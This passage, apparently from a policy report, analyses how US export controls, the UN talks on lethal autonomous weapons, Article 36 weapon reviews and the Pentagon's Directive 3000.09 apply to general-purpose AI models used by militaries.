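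Screening is much less useful when the customer is acceptable. A developer that sells weights to a friendly country's army may not need a licence, in which case no export official asks how the model performs. Tech Policy Press adds that a single model can support scientific research and military planning for many users at once, so knowing that a customer is civilian may reveal little about how the model is used.

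BIS could base a control on a model's capabilities. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical parameters that concern it and publish them in a temporary category of its control list. BIS already uses a measure of processing performance for chips. Models have no comparable measure of military usefulness, so someone would first have to develop tests for it.

### A foreign military with closed weights

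Suppose the developer in case 4 is American and has not published the weights. If BIS had enforced 4E091, the developer would have needed a licence to sell them to most foreign armies. Now the answer depends on which army is buying:

- Chinese military intelligence: the developer needs a licence under 744.22.
- A Russian army unit: it needs one under 744.21, and sanctions may prohibit the sale anyway.
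- An ordinary Chinese army unit: 744.21 does not require a licence for unlisted weights. The developer would need one if the unit were on the Entity List, or if Commerce sent it a letter like Anthropic's.
- The army of a friendly country: it probably needs no licence, unless someone has tuned the model for a weapon.

The gap for ordinary Chinese units may matter little in practice, since a US developer is unlikely to make such a sale without asking Commerce first, and Commerce can act within hours. But because of the gap, removing 4E091 left no rule that covers these weights automatically.

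Screening customers does not stop a foreign military from stealing the weights. The thief has broken US law, but the developer did not choose to export anything, and the end-use rules do not specify how well it must protect the weights.

### A foreign military with open weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, a foreign military can download them without an export licence. 15 CFR 734.7 excludes unclassified technology and software from the Export Administration Regulations, with narrow exceptions, once anyone can obtain and pass them on without restriction. The military end-use rules then don't apply either, because they cover only items under those regulations. Whether a release qualifies depends on its licence terms, since some developers let people download weights but restrict what they may do with them. Harvard Law Review links the exemption to the free access to information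 that the First Amendment of the US Constitution protects.

The exemption for published weights also reflects a practical limit on export controls. A developer that posts weights publicly has no customer to screen and may never learn that a military downloaded them. Chinese developers publish many of the most capable open-weight models, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes, and anyone can run them anywhere. A US rule against publication would not remove those models from the internet.

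Open-weight models may also get less government testing. In November 2026 the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (聯合新聞網, *開放權重AI模型 再成華府焦點*) relayed a Reuters report that the Trump administration had told leading developers it would leave open-weight models out of its voluntary safety tests. The programme would therefore not examine the models that export controls cannot keep from a foreign military.

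Some controls still apply after publication. US persons may need a licence under 744.6 to help a foreign military-intelligence agency adapt the model, and the agency may need advanced chips that BIS restricts. Weights tuned for a weapon may also fall under the arms rules, and the State Department does not accept that a person can free technical data from those rules simply by posting it online. In 2013 it told Defense Distributed, a US group that had published files for 3D-printing a gun, to take them down while it decided whether they were technical data. By then people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times.

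## Why United Nations talks on autonomous weapons do not reach general-purpose models

The AI laws of the EU and the three US states do not name conventional weapons. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibits or restricts those that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols deal with particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). States have discussed whether to add rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

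The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Since 2017, the detailed work has been done by a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which UN documents call the GGE on LAWS. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the possible contents of a future agreement, without deciding whether that agreement would be legally binding. The mandate covered emerging technologies "in the area of" these weapons, according to the agenda in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), so it did not extend to military AI in general.

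The group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced in 2024 and kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025 has five parts, which delegates call boxes, covering the definition of autonomous weapons, the application of international humanitarian law, prohibitions and restrictions, precautions such as testing, and accountability. The group changed the text several times in 2026 before adopting a final report in September.

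### How the text defines an autonomous weapon

Box I of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". The combination must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in while it does so. A system still counts if a person set the target's parameters or if an army uses it only to destroy objects.

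India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to include all three verbs, because they feared that without "identify" it would cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*).

The chair's June 2026 version kept the verbs but moved "functionally integrated" so that it described the components. The new text referred to "one or more weapons and functionally integrated technological components", according to *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a Lieber Institute article by Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter. This wording fits an AI model that a contractor has built into a drone.

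On 4 September the chair also stated for the record that the definition depends on the words "is capable of", not on a system's purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them, according to an automatic UN transcript. A gun turret sold for defending a ship would therefore count if it could find and attack targets by itself. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a system's legal class depends largely on the purpose its provider states.

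The chair also explained that a weapon remains within the definition if officers give it a category of target, such as a type of vehicle, and it selects which objects to attack. If officers instead identify a particular enemy formation and send the weapon against it, they have chosen the targets themselves.

### What "context-appropriate human judgement and control" means

Box III says that states need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. The phrase does not mean that a person must approve every strike. States should instead take measures such as these:

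- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that those responsible can anticipate the effects;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through machine learning during the mission;
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
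- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Bruun and colleagues describe the phrase as a compromise between states that want "meaningful human control" and states that think the necessary human involvement depends on the situation. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control. The United States regarded control and judgement as useful guidance but not an existing legal requirement.

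Lawyers also disagree about how much of the legal assessment a person can finish before launch. As Sari describes the ICRC's view, the attack begins when someone activates the weapon, and that person must be satisfied at that moment that every possible strike will be lawful. Sari objects that the law requires attackers to verify the specific object they are about to hit, which nobody can do before launch if the weapon chooses the object afterwards. An officer may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object the weapon later detects is a launcher or a civilian van.

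Sari's example is the Harpy, a munition that circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives on a match. People compile the library and decide how close a match must be, but the weapon selects which radar to attack. Sari concludes that states may delegate this verification only where the operator can anticipate how well the machine will perform it. The ICRC would instead set strict limits on targets, time and area so that the user can foresee the strikes. Both approaches depend on evidence of how the weapon behaves, so the text's provisions on testing are important.

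### Prohibitions, testing and the cuts of September 2026

The rolling text prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. States may not use a weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or, for some other reason, cannot be used lawfully under humanitarian law. They also may not use one whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires.

Most of this restates existing law, and the ICRC wanted more. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would also limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. They could not then be used to attack a civilian bus that soldiers had used temporarily.

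Box IV covers testing and applies before deployment and, where relevant, throughout the weapon's life. States "should" test and evaluate the weapon, including through realistic simulations of its use, so that people understand its capabilities and limitations. They should also conduct legal reviews, train operators, and reduce both bias in data sets and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The December text does not set a pass mark or specify which tasks a test must include. It encourages states to exchange practices on legal reviews voluntarily but does not require them to show the test results to anyone else.

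An early version of the text would have given the tests a clearer standard by calling on states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. The December text omitted these words, as Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) complained in January. A similar requirement had returned by June, and the ICRC urged states to keep it, but the final report left it out.

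The group officially adopted that report on 4 September, although the chair had stopped the clock and the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and other states weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The table shows the changes that matter most for developers and testing.

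| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The system can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | The system "is capable of" this, whatever its purpose |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at both stages | No reference to either |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | States shall refrain from these if the weapon cannot comply with humanitarian law | Paragraph deleted |
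| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Omitted, then restored in June 2026 | No reference |
| Ethical considerations | Commanders give them due regard | No reference |

The report still contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. According to the chair's summary, these measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

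### Why a general-purpose model falls outside the text

The September definition depends on capability, as the EU's duties on the most advanced models do, but the capability has to belong to a weapon system. A model on a company's servers may be able to recognise a tank in a photograph and plan a route to it, but it cannot attack the tank until someone connects it to a weapon. Until then, the model is outside the definition, even if it would be very good at choosing targets.

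The boundary is less clear for a model that directs armed drones from a data centre. Neither the December nor the June wording requires the components to be inside the weapon, so the model could count as one even if it runs on its developer's computers and also has civilian users. The text would then apply to the drones and the model together, but not to the model as a product for the developer's other customers.

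The text also places its duties on states. Under Box II, humanitarian law binds "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals", and Box V holds them responsible for their decisions about these weapons. An engineer might be liable for knowingly helping with a war crime, but neither box requires a company to assess what it sells. Box V requires states to prevent violations of international law by people on their territory. A government could cite this duty when regulating a developer, although putting an untested model on the market is not in itself such a violation.

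States can pass their duties on through contracts. At the group's meeting in March 2026, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) presented a study of military procurement. According to a summary from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, procurement is when states specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and check that a system works. A ministry could demand test results from the model's developer at this stage. The contract would oblige the developer to provide them, but only for the uses the ministry had in mind.

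Box IV refers to legal reviews during the "study, development, acquisition, or adoption" of an autonomous weapon. Companies usually train general-purpose models before anyone has decided to build a particular weapon around them, so the state has no weapon to review at that stage.

Decision-support systems fall outside the talks for a different reason: a person still selects the target. UNODA's *What are LAWS?* gives the example of a computer-vision system that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them itself. Conn (2025) warns in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that decision-support systems may lead to many more civilian deaths even though humans remain in charge. Lawyers and policymakers who focus on autonomous weapons could overlook these systems.

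The definition may be sensible for a weapons treaty. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI, and the December text never mentions artificial intelligence, although it refers to machine learning and data sets. Rules that applied to general-purpose models would miss a weapon that matches radar signals against a library, and they would cover much software that nobody will ever connect to a weapon.

### Clauses that would have reached further upstream

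The December text came closest to addressing developers in its final paragraph on prohibitions and restrictions, which said that states must take these into account in "the design, development, and use" of autonomous weapons. A contractor designing a drone could have expected its government to turn that into technical requirements, some of which might have concerned the model. The adopted report no longer mentions design or development.

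The deleted paragraph on manufacture and transfer would not have covered the weights of a general-purpose model, because it applied to finished weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law. On 3 September the chair explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. He removed the paragraph but said the issue could return in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the decision.

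Armenia wanted the text to address transfers of "military technologies incorporating autonomous capabilities" and the risk that they would reach someone other than the intended recipient. Depending on the drafting, that might have covered a targeting module sold separately from the weapon, but it would have been hard to apply to an ordinary commercial model, which is not a military technology when it leaves the developer. The chair's revised text did not include the issue.

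The provision on modifications has a more practical connection to general-purpose models. Under Box IV, states should review changes that significantly affect how an existing weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Replacing the model in a contractor's drone with the developer's newest version could easily meet that test, even if nothing else in the drone changed. The state would have to know about the update to review it, and the text does not require the developer to announce it.

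The provision on bias in data sets raises a similar problem. A state that wants to know whether a drone's model was trained on enough pictures of civilian lorries may need information that only the developer has. Türkiye said for the record that it understood nothing in the report to require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. This was one state's interpretation, but no other delegation asked to speak when the chair invited further comments.

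### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group's report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on Saturday 21 November. By then the states that wanted negotiations had a majority. In November 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) had said in a working paper on behalf of 42 parties that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporters, 70 of them parties to the convention.

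Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, urged states to negotiate a new protocol within one year.

Russia and the United States opposed binding rules. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia had said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control, according to a transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The convention requires consensus, so 70 supporters could not outvote these objections.

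The conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the parties agreed on "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". CNA gives the agreed verb as "elaborate". In both accounts, the instrument's legal status remains open.

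Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible, according to Anews. She acknowledged the Secretary-General had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the conference a missed opportunity and regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots objected to a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of the international law advocacy group Lex International said states had put off the decision for another two years.

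These judgements differ mainly on whether two more years will produce binding rules. A binding protocol would affect armies greatly, since it could turn the recommendation to test autonomous weapons into an obligation. It would affect developers of general-purpose models much less, because the new mandate still concerns lethal autonomous weapon systems and a protocol along the lines of the September report would bind states.

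### Separate discussions in the General Assembly

States frustrated by the consensus rule can turn to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution, though such resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does. The Assembly passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, with Austria as a leading sponsor. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved another in October 2026. The ICRC says 163 states used that resolution to call for negotiating an instrument.

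The Assembly's discussions cover more situations than the convention's. Its resolution of December 2024 led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. According to Bruun and colleagues, many participants welcomed the chance to discuss human rights, police use of autonomous weapons, and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. Most states still preferred the convention as the main forum. If they changed their minds, they could negotiate in the Assembly or outside the UN, as states did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

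The General Assembly discusses military AI separately from autonomous weapons, and includes systems that are not weapons. In 2025 the Secretary-General published his first report on the subject, and the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026 on how military AI affects peace and security. These discussions are the natural UN forum for considering a targeting system that only advises a commander. But Bruun and colleagues found that many of the conversations on AI and security in 2025 were still about terminology and the main concerns, and had not reached concrete measures.

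UN members also agreed in 2025 to create an independent scientific panel on AI, which Bruun and colleagues treat as part of the work on civilian AI. A model that a company sells to both hospitals and armies could come up in any of these discussions, but none has a mandate to test it. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) suggests that states may be missing an opportunity to align the talks on autonomous weapons with the wider ones on military AI. Better alignment could at least keep delegates from overlooking decision support when they discuss weapons.

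### A target list and a drone that chooses its own targets

In case 2, a defence ministry uses the model to rank possible targets and a commander decides which to attack. The system does not engage targets itself, so it is not an autonomous weapon under any version of the definition, even if the commander approves each recommendation within seconds. Humanitarian law still requires the commander to verify the target, but the expert group's text would not require the ministry to test the ranking software.

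The answer could change if the ministry connected the list to armed drones that attacked the highest-ranked target unless the commander objected within ten seconds. The software and the drones together could then identify, select and attack a target while the commander did nothing. The ministry might argue that the chance to object counts as human intervention, but the definition depends on what the system can do without that intervention.

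In case 3, the contractor's drone selects and attacks targets after launch, so it falls within the definition. Under the December text, the state that buys the drone should test it in realistic simulations, limit where and for how long it operates, and make sure its operators understand its weaknesses. A good test would show how often the drone mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, and so would measure part of what the model can do.

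The results would apply only to that drone, with its own cameras, software and instructions. If another contractor built the same model into a different drone, the buyer would need new tests and might never see the earlier results. The text also does not require a state to send its test results to the model's developer. Even the buyer's own testing is only a recommendation for now, because the September report sets out elements for a possible instrument. Any binding duty to check the weapon would have to come from existing law.

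## Legal reviews of new weapons under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, required legal reviews of new weapons long before the UN talks on autonomous weapons began. A state that has joined the protocol must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies when the state studies, develops, buys or adopts one. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, some governments proposed during the drafting that an international body make this assessment, but few others supported the idea. Each state therefore reviews its own weapons, and the article places no duty on the companies that make them.

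### Which states hold reviews

The protocol had 174 parties in 2016, when the ICRC (2016) knew of only 15 to 20 states that conducted their own reviews. Many others relied on information from manufacturers or on another state's findings. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) still puts the number below 20, but that figure comes from a 2019 article in The Strategist, *Keeping up with conflict*. Some states may also review weapons without telling anyone. For the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) sent governments a questionnaire and described the procedures of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and six in continental Europe.

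The United States has not joined the protocol. It told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states even without a treaty. It has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before the protocol existed. The Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* traces the review requirement to the Pentagon's Directive 5000.01, on acquisition, and to Army Regulation 27-53, which covers the development, procurement and fielding of weapons. Because the reviews are required only by policy, the Pentagon can narrow or speed them up without breaching Article 36.

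A state that isn't bound by Article 36 may still have a more limited duty to review new weapons. The first article of the Geneva Conventions requires all states to "respect and ensure respect" for humanitarian law, and Buchan argues that they can only do this if they check a weapon before it reaches the battlefield. Unlike the duty in Article 36, this one doesn't start when a state first studies a weapon, and it concerns only humanitarian law. Article 36 also covers human rights law, environmental law and any other international rules that bind the state.

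### How reviewers examine a weapon

Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure. The ICRC's guide, Lawand's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), derives one from the treaty and from what states do:

1. The reviewers decide whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare, and whether it is new. A weapon that other armies have used for decades is new to a state that is buying it for the first time.
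2. They look for a specific ban in treaties or customary law. Biological and chemical weapons fail here, as do lasers designed to blind people.
3. If they find no specific ban, they apply the general rules. A weapon must not cause soldiers suffering that serves no military purpose. It must also be possible to direct it at a particular military target and to limit its effects. Another rule concerns widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.
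4. If no existing rule covers the weapon, they consider "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", a phrase that lawyers call the Martens clause. Buchan rejects the view that the clause is a separate test and treats it as an aid to interpreting other rules.
5. They approve the weapon, approve it with conditions, ask for changes or reject it.

Reviewers judge the weapon in its normal or expected use. They don't have to foresee every misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon. Lawand recommends a first review while the weapon is still a concept, further reviews as it develops, and a decision before the state signs a production or purchase contract. Part of the reason is cost, because a state that waits may spend years on a weapon it cannot lawfully use.

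Reviewers use test results as evidence on the points the guide lists, which include the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, failure rates, the area the weapon affects and the wounds it causes. Lawand adds that reviewers should be able to order further tests. They assess whether a weapon is lawful rather than how well it works. A drone that often misses tanks and hits empty desert may be a poor purchase without being unlawful, but one that confuses tanks with buses raises a legal problem.

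Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects its own targets. In tests, it distinguishes soldiers from civilians well when it drives slowly over firm ground in good weather, but much less well at speed, on rough ground or in rain. The reviewers could approve it and give commanders a checklist of conditions for using it.

AI makes test results harder to interpret. Developers often can't explain why a neural network gives the answers it does, so a good record may be partly luck. The training data may not match the conditions where the army fights. Some systems keep learning after the test, and an enemy can exploit weaknesses in others, for instance by altering a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport. Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to show that the system is predictable and secure. If they cannot, he suggests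 that reviewers confine it to defensive use or stable surroundings, require direct human control, or reject it.

Vestner and Rossi argue in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* that reviews of AI used in targeting must include the law on choosing and attacking targets. Reviewers normally ask only whether a weapon can be used lawfully, and a commander decides during an operation whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians. When software takes over part of that assessment, someone has to check the software as well.

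### Whether a general-purpose model is a means of warfare

A weapon, in the usual legal sense, is an instrument for carrying out attacks, which are acts of violence against an adversary. A general-purpose model that answers questions on a company's server isn't a weapon. General-purpose models come closest to being weapons in cyber operations, because some states, including France, Germany and Japan, also count certain operations that disable computer systems or alter data as attacks. If an army from one of these states used a model to autonomously break into and disable enemy networks, it would probably have to review the model, or at least the software built around it, as a weapon.

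"Means of warfare" is a wider category than weapons. Buchan uses a definition that covers non-weapon equipment that has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". Under this definition, a surveillance system needs a review if it processes information that an army uses to choose targets, but software for mapping terrain or navigating a ship does not need one.

Buchan applies the definition to two systems that Israel used in its war with Hamas. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as possible targets. Human analysts examine the suggestions from both systems, and officers make the final decision. He concludes that both are still means of warfare because they help the army find what to attack.

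The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, reaches the same conclusion by different reasoning. It treats AI inside a weapon as a means of warfare and AI that influences how an army uses its weapons as part of the method of warfare. In the ICRC's view, states must review a decision-support system if it is part of a weapon system or of the process in which they expect to use a weapon system. For other systems involved in decisions to use force or detain people, the ICRC recommends a review at least as good practice.

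The choice between "means" and "method" therefore makes little difference to a state bound by Article 36. It matters much more in the United States, which reviews only "weapons or weapon systems". A 1979 US Army definition limits a weapon system to the weapon and the components that directly injure people or damage property. A program that puts a ranked list on a commander's screen would hardly meet that definition. The Netherlands and Switzerland use a broader test, which includes a targeting sensor in the review of a missile if the sensor is installed as a critical part of the missile system. A model that guides a drone to its target would qualify under that test, but a ranking tool separate from any weapon might not.

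### When the duty begins

Nothing in these definitions depends on how capable a model is. What counts is the role that a state gives it, so the same model can need no review in one office and a full one in the next. Applied to the life of a general-purpose model, the rules give roughly these results for a state that has joined the protocol:

| Event | Does the state have to review the model? |
|---|---|
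| A company trains a model and puts it on general sale | Probably not, because no state is studying a weapon |
| A defence ministry buys access to translate letters | No, because the model has no part in targeting |
| The ministry considers using it to rank targets | Yes, on the approach of Buchan and the ICRC |
| A contractor tunes it for the ministry's targeting work | Yes, because the contractor is developing the system for the state |
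| A contractor builds it into an armed drone for the ministry | Yes, as part of the weapon |

The change from the second row to the third requires no new purchase or technical work. Buchan describes a similar case, in which a state develops surveillance software for its police and the duty to review begins once the state decides that the software would also be useful in war. An army that already has a general-purpose model on its office computers could reach that point when a staff officer proposes using it for target lists, and the lawyers would know about the proposal only if somebody told them.

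Buchan also thinks that a state can "study" a private company's product before any army wants it, when officials examine the product to meet the state's own legal obligations, for example before granting an export licence. This could bring the review forward considerably for a missile maker. It is unlikely to do so for a general-purpose model, because the model is not a weapon and export officials mostly examine the buyer.

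### Updates to a model already in service

Developers replace or retrain their models far more often than armies replace guns. Under Lawand's guide, a state must review an existing weapon again if a modification alters its function or was made after the weapon passed an earlier review. New evidence about how the weapon performs is also a reason to review it again.

States and scholars disagree about how much a weapon must change before it needs a new review. Buchan requires a material change, judged case by case. Under his test, an army would need a new review if it altered defensive cyber software to pursue attackers into their own networks, but not if it made an AI-enabled drone lighter to save fuel. He rejects continuous review throughout a system's life, whereas Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons from their conception through their time in service. The United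 Kingdom's published policy from 2016 requires another review after any change in a system's use or capability. The ICRC asks for an updated review whenever a state uses a decision-support system in a new way, or modifies it in a way that alters its function or effects.

All of these tests are hard to apply to a general-purpose model. A new version may have the same name, interface and task but classify different vehicles as hostile. Nobody can tell from the developer's announcement whether the change is material. To find out whether the update needs a review, the army would have to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. It could avoid this by insisting on a fixed version in its contract, but it would then miss later improvements.

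Buchan's threshold seems workable for hardware, but models should probably also undergo a routine comparison test after each update, with a full legal review only if the behaviour relevant to targeting has changed. In a separate recommendation on testing, the ICRC similarly asks developers to re-test a system after a relevant modification, and also when reports from actual use show that its results fall short of expectations.

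Armies may look to cyber operations for precedents, because cyber weapons, like AI tools that learn, change after their first review. Vestner and Borgesano (*Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, 2025) use that experience to consider when a learning AI tool should be reviewed again. Frequent modification by many people is also a problem in current wars. In April 2026 the ICRC held an expert exchange in Kyiv on reviewing weapons whose development, purchase and modification are decentralised, according to HLS PILAC, a Harvard Law School research programme.

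### What a review leaves out

Outsiders rarely learn the results of reviews. Buchan reports that states tend to conduct them in secret and often classify them. In 2006, however, Lawand noted that most US review reports were unclassified and that people could request them under freedom of information law. States that have joined the protocol must share their procedures with one another if asked, but not their findings. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the provision, adds that no international body checks whether states comply and that states have no agreed standards for reviews. Two armies that buy the same model could test it on different tasks and reach opposite conclusions without either learning of the other's result.

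A review also has little to do with proliferation, the spread of weapons to more users, because the reviewers ask whether their own state could use the weapon lawfully. A state that makes weapons for export must review those too, but the legal question is the same. A cheap, accurate drone with good target recognition would do well in such a review, and the same qualities would attract an armed group.

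The rule therefore does not cover the private group in case 1, because the group is not a state and no government is adopting a weapon when the group uses a model to help build armed drones. Even a government reviewing the same model for its own forces would look at its own expected use and would not have to consider what the group might do.

The advocacy group Article 36 argued in its paper that national reviews are too narrow for autonomous weapons because they leave aside ethical and political objections to machines that decide whom to kill. It preferred a negotiated agreement. Israel, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, told a UN meeting in the same year that legal reviews were the best way to ensure that states use only lawful means of warfare. Israel's argument is persuasive when a particular system is defective, because a reviewer with test results can reject or restrict it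 without waiting for a treaty, but it is weaker while most states have no known review procedure.

### Ten days for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to get counter-drone equipment to troops faster. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days after reviewers have the required information. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a five-page document aimed mainly at bases, infrastructure and other sites within the United States, but does not mention the 10-day limit.

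The memorandum also puts pressure on officials in other ways. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation. If early tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim or conditional approval while others finish the paperwork. A service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

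Ten days may be enough to review many of these weapons. A device that jams a drone's radio link raises few questions about suffering, and the time limit excludes testing, which must be done first. The deadline would be tighter for a gun that identifies and shoots down drones by itself. Reviewers would want to know how often it mistakes a civilian aircraft for a drone, and if the test report lacked that information, they would have to choose between asking for more data and meeting the deadline. The treatment of sensors also follows the narrow US category, whereas under Buchan's approach a sensor that feeds a targeting process can itself be a means of warfare.

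### The ministry's target list and the contractor's drone

If the ministry in case 2 belongs to a state that has joined the protocol, Buchan and the ICRC would both require a legal review of its target-ranking system, even though the EU AI Act exempts the system and the UN text on autonomous weapons does not cover it. The reviewers would need to know how often the system ranks a civilian vehicle as a target and how readily tired officers accept its suggestions. They might approve it on condition that an analyst confirms every target from a second source.

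The Pentagon could reasonably conclude that its policy does not require a review of the ranking system, because the system is neither a weapon nor part of one. Its lawyers might review it anyway, but an outsider could not count on that.

The ICRC also addresses some of its recommendations to developers, whom it defines as everyone engaged in designing, developing or programming a decision-support system. It wants them to test the system in simulations of armed conflict with realistic numbers of civilians. The recommendations are not binding, and a company that supplied only the underlying model might argue that it did not develop the ministry's system.

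Case 3 is simpler at the start, because an armed drone is a weapon under every definition, including the American one. The model is also part of the weapon system. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome, which detects incoming rockets and fires at them, as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a target to engaging it, and the contractor's drone works the same way. The state that buys the drone must conduct its own review. Lawand says explicitly that the buyer cannot simply accept the manufacturer's assurance or another state's conclusion.

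She also advises the buyer to obtain all relevant information from the vendor before the purchase. Here the vendor is the contractor, which may know little about the model's training data or the developer's tests. Article 36 does not oblige the developer to provide this information, so the reviewers may have to rely on testing the drone as a whole and attaching conditions to its use.

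## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems

The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on weapons that choose their targets in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, calls the 2012 version the world's first policy on such weapons. The directive applies to every part of the department, but it applies to the department's suppliers only through their contracts.

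### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even when an operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, point them out, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

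The directive distinguishes a particular group of targets from a type of target, as the chair of the UN talks does. A drone can be semi-autonomous if an officer sends it against one tank column, but it is autonomous if the officer tells it to destroy any tank of a certain model within ten kilometres.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what people intend it to do. A drone built on a general-purpose model could meet both definitions if the model can choose targets but the drone's makers reserve that choice for an operator. A weapon intended only for semi-autonomous use does not need the directive's extra approvals, even if it could operate autonomously. Commanders would need approval to later use it as an autonomous weapon or modify it to be one.

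Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Horowitz says the phrase means an informed human decision before the use of force, and that the drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop".

One of Horowitz's examples is Phalanx, a gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. When too many missiles approach for a person to track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode. Another is a hypothetical missile that finds enemy aircraft with computer vision after launch and that nobody can call back. Horowitz considers the human judgment sufficient in both cases, because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator activated the weapon. He expects an autonomous tank to need much closer oversight, since it would face more varied situations and targets. By this reasoning,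 the appropriate level of human involvement depends partly on how reliably the weapon performs in its surroundings, which the Pentagon can only learn from tests.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

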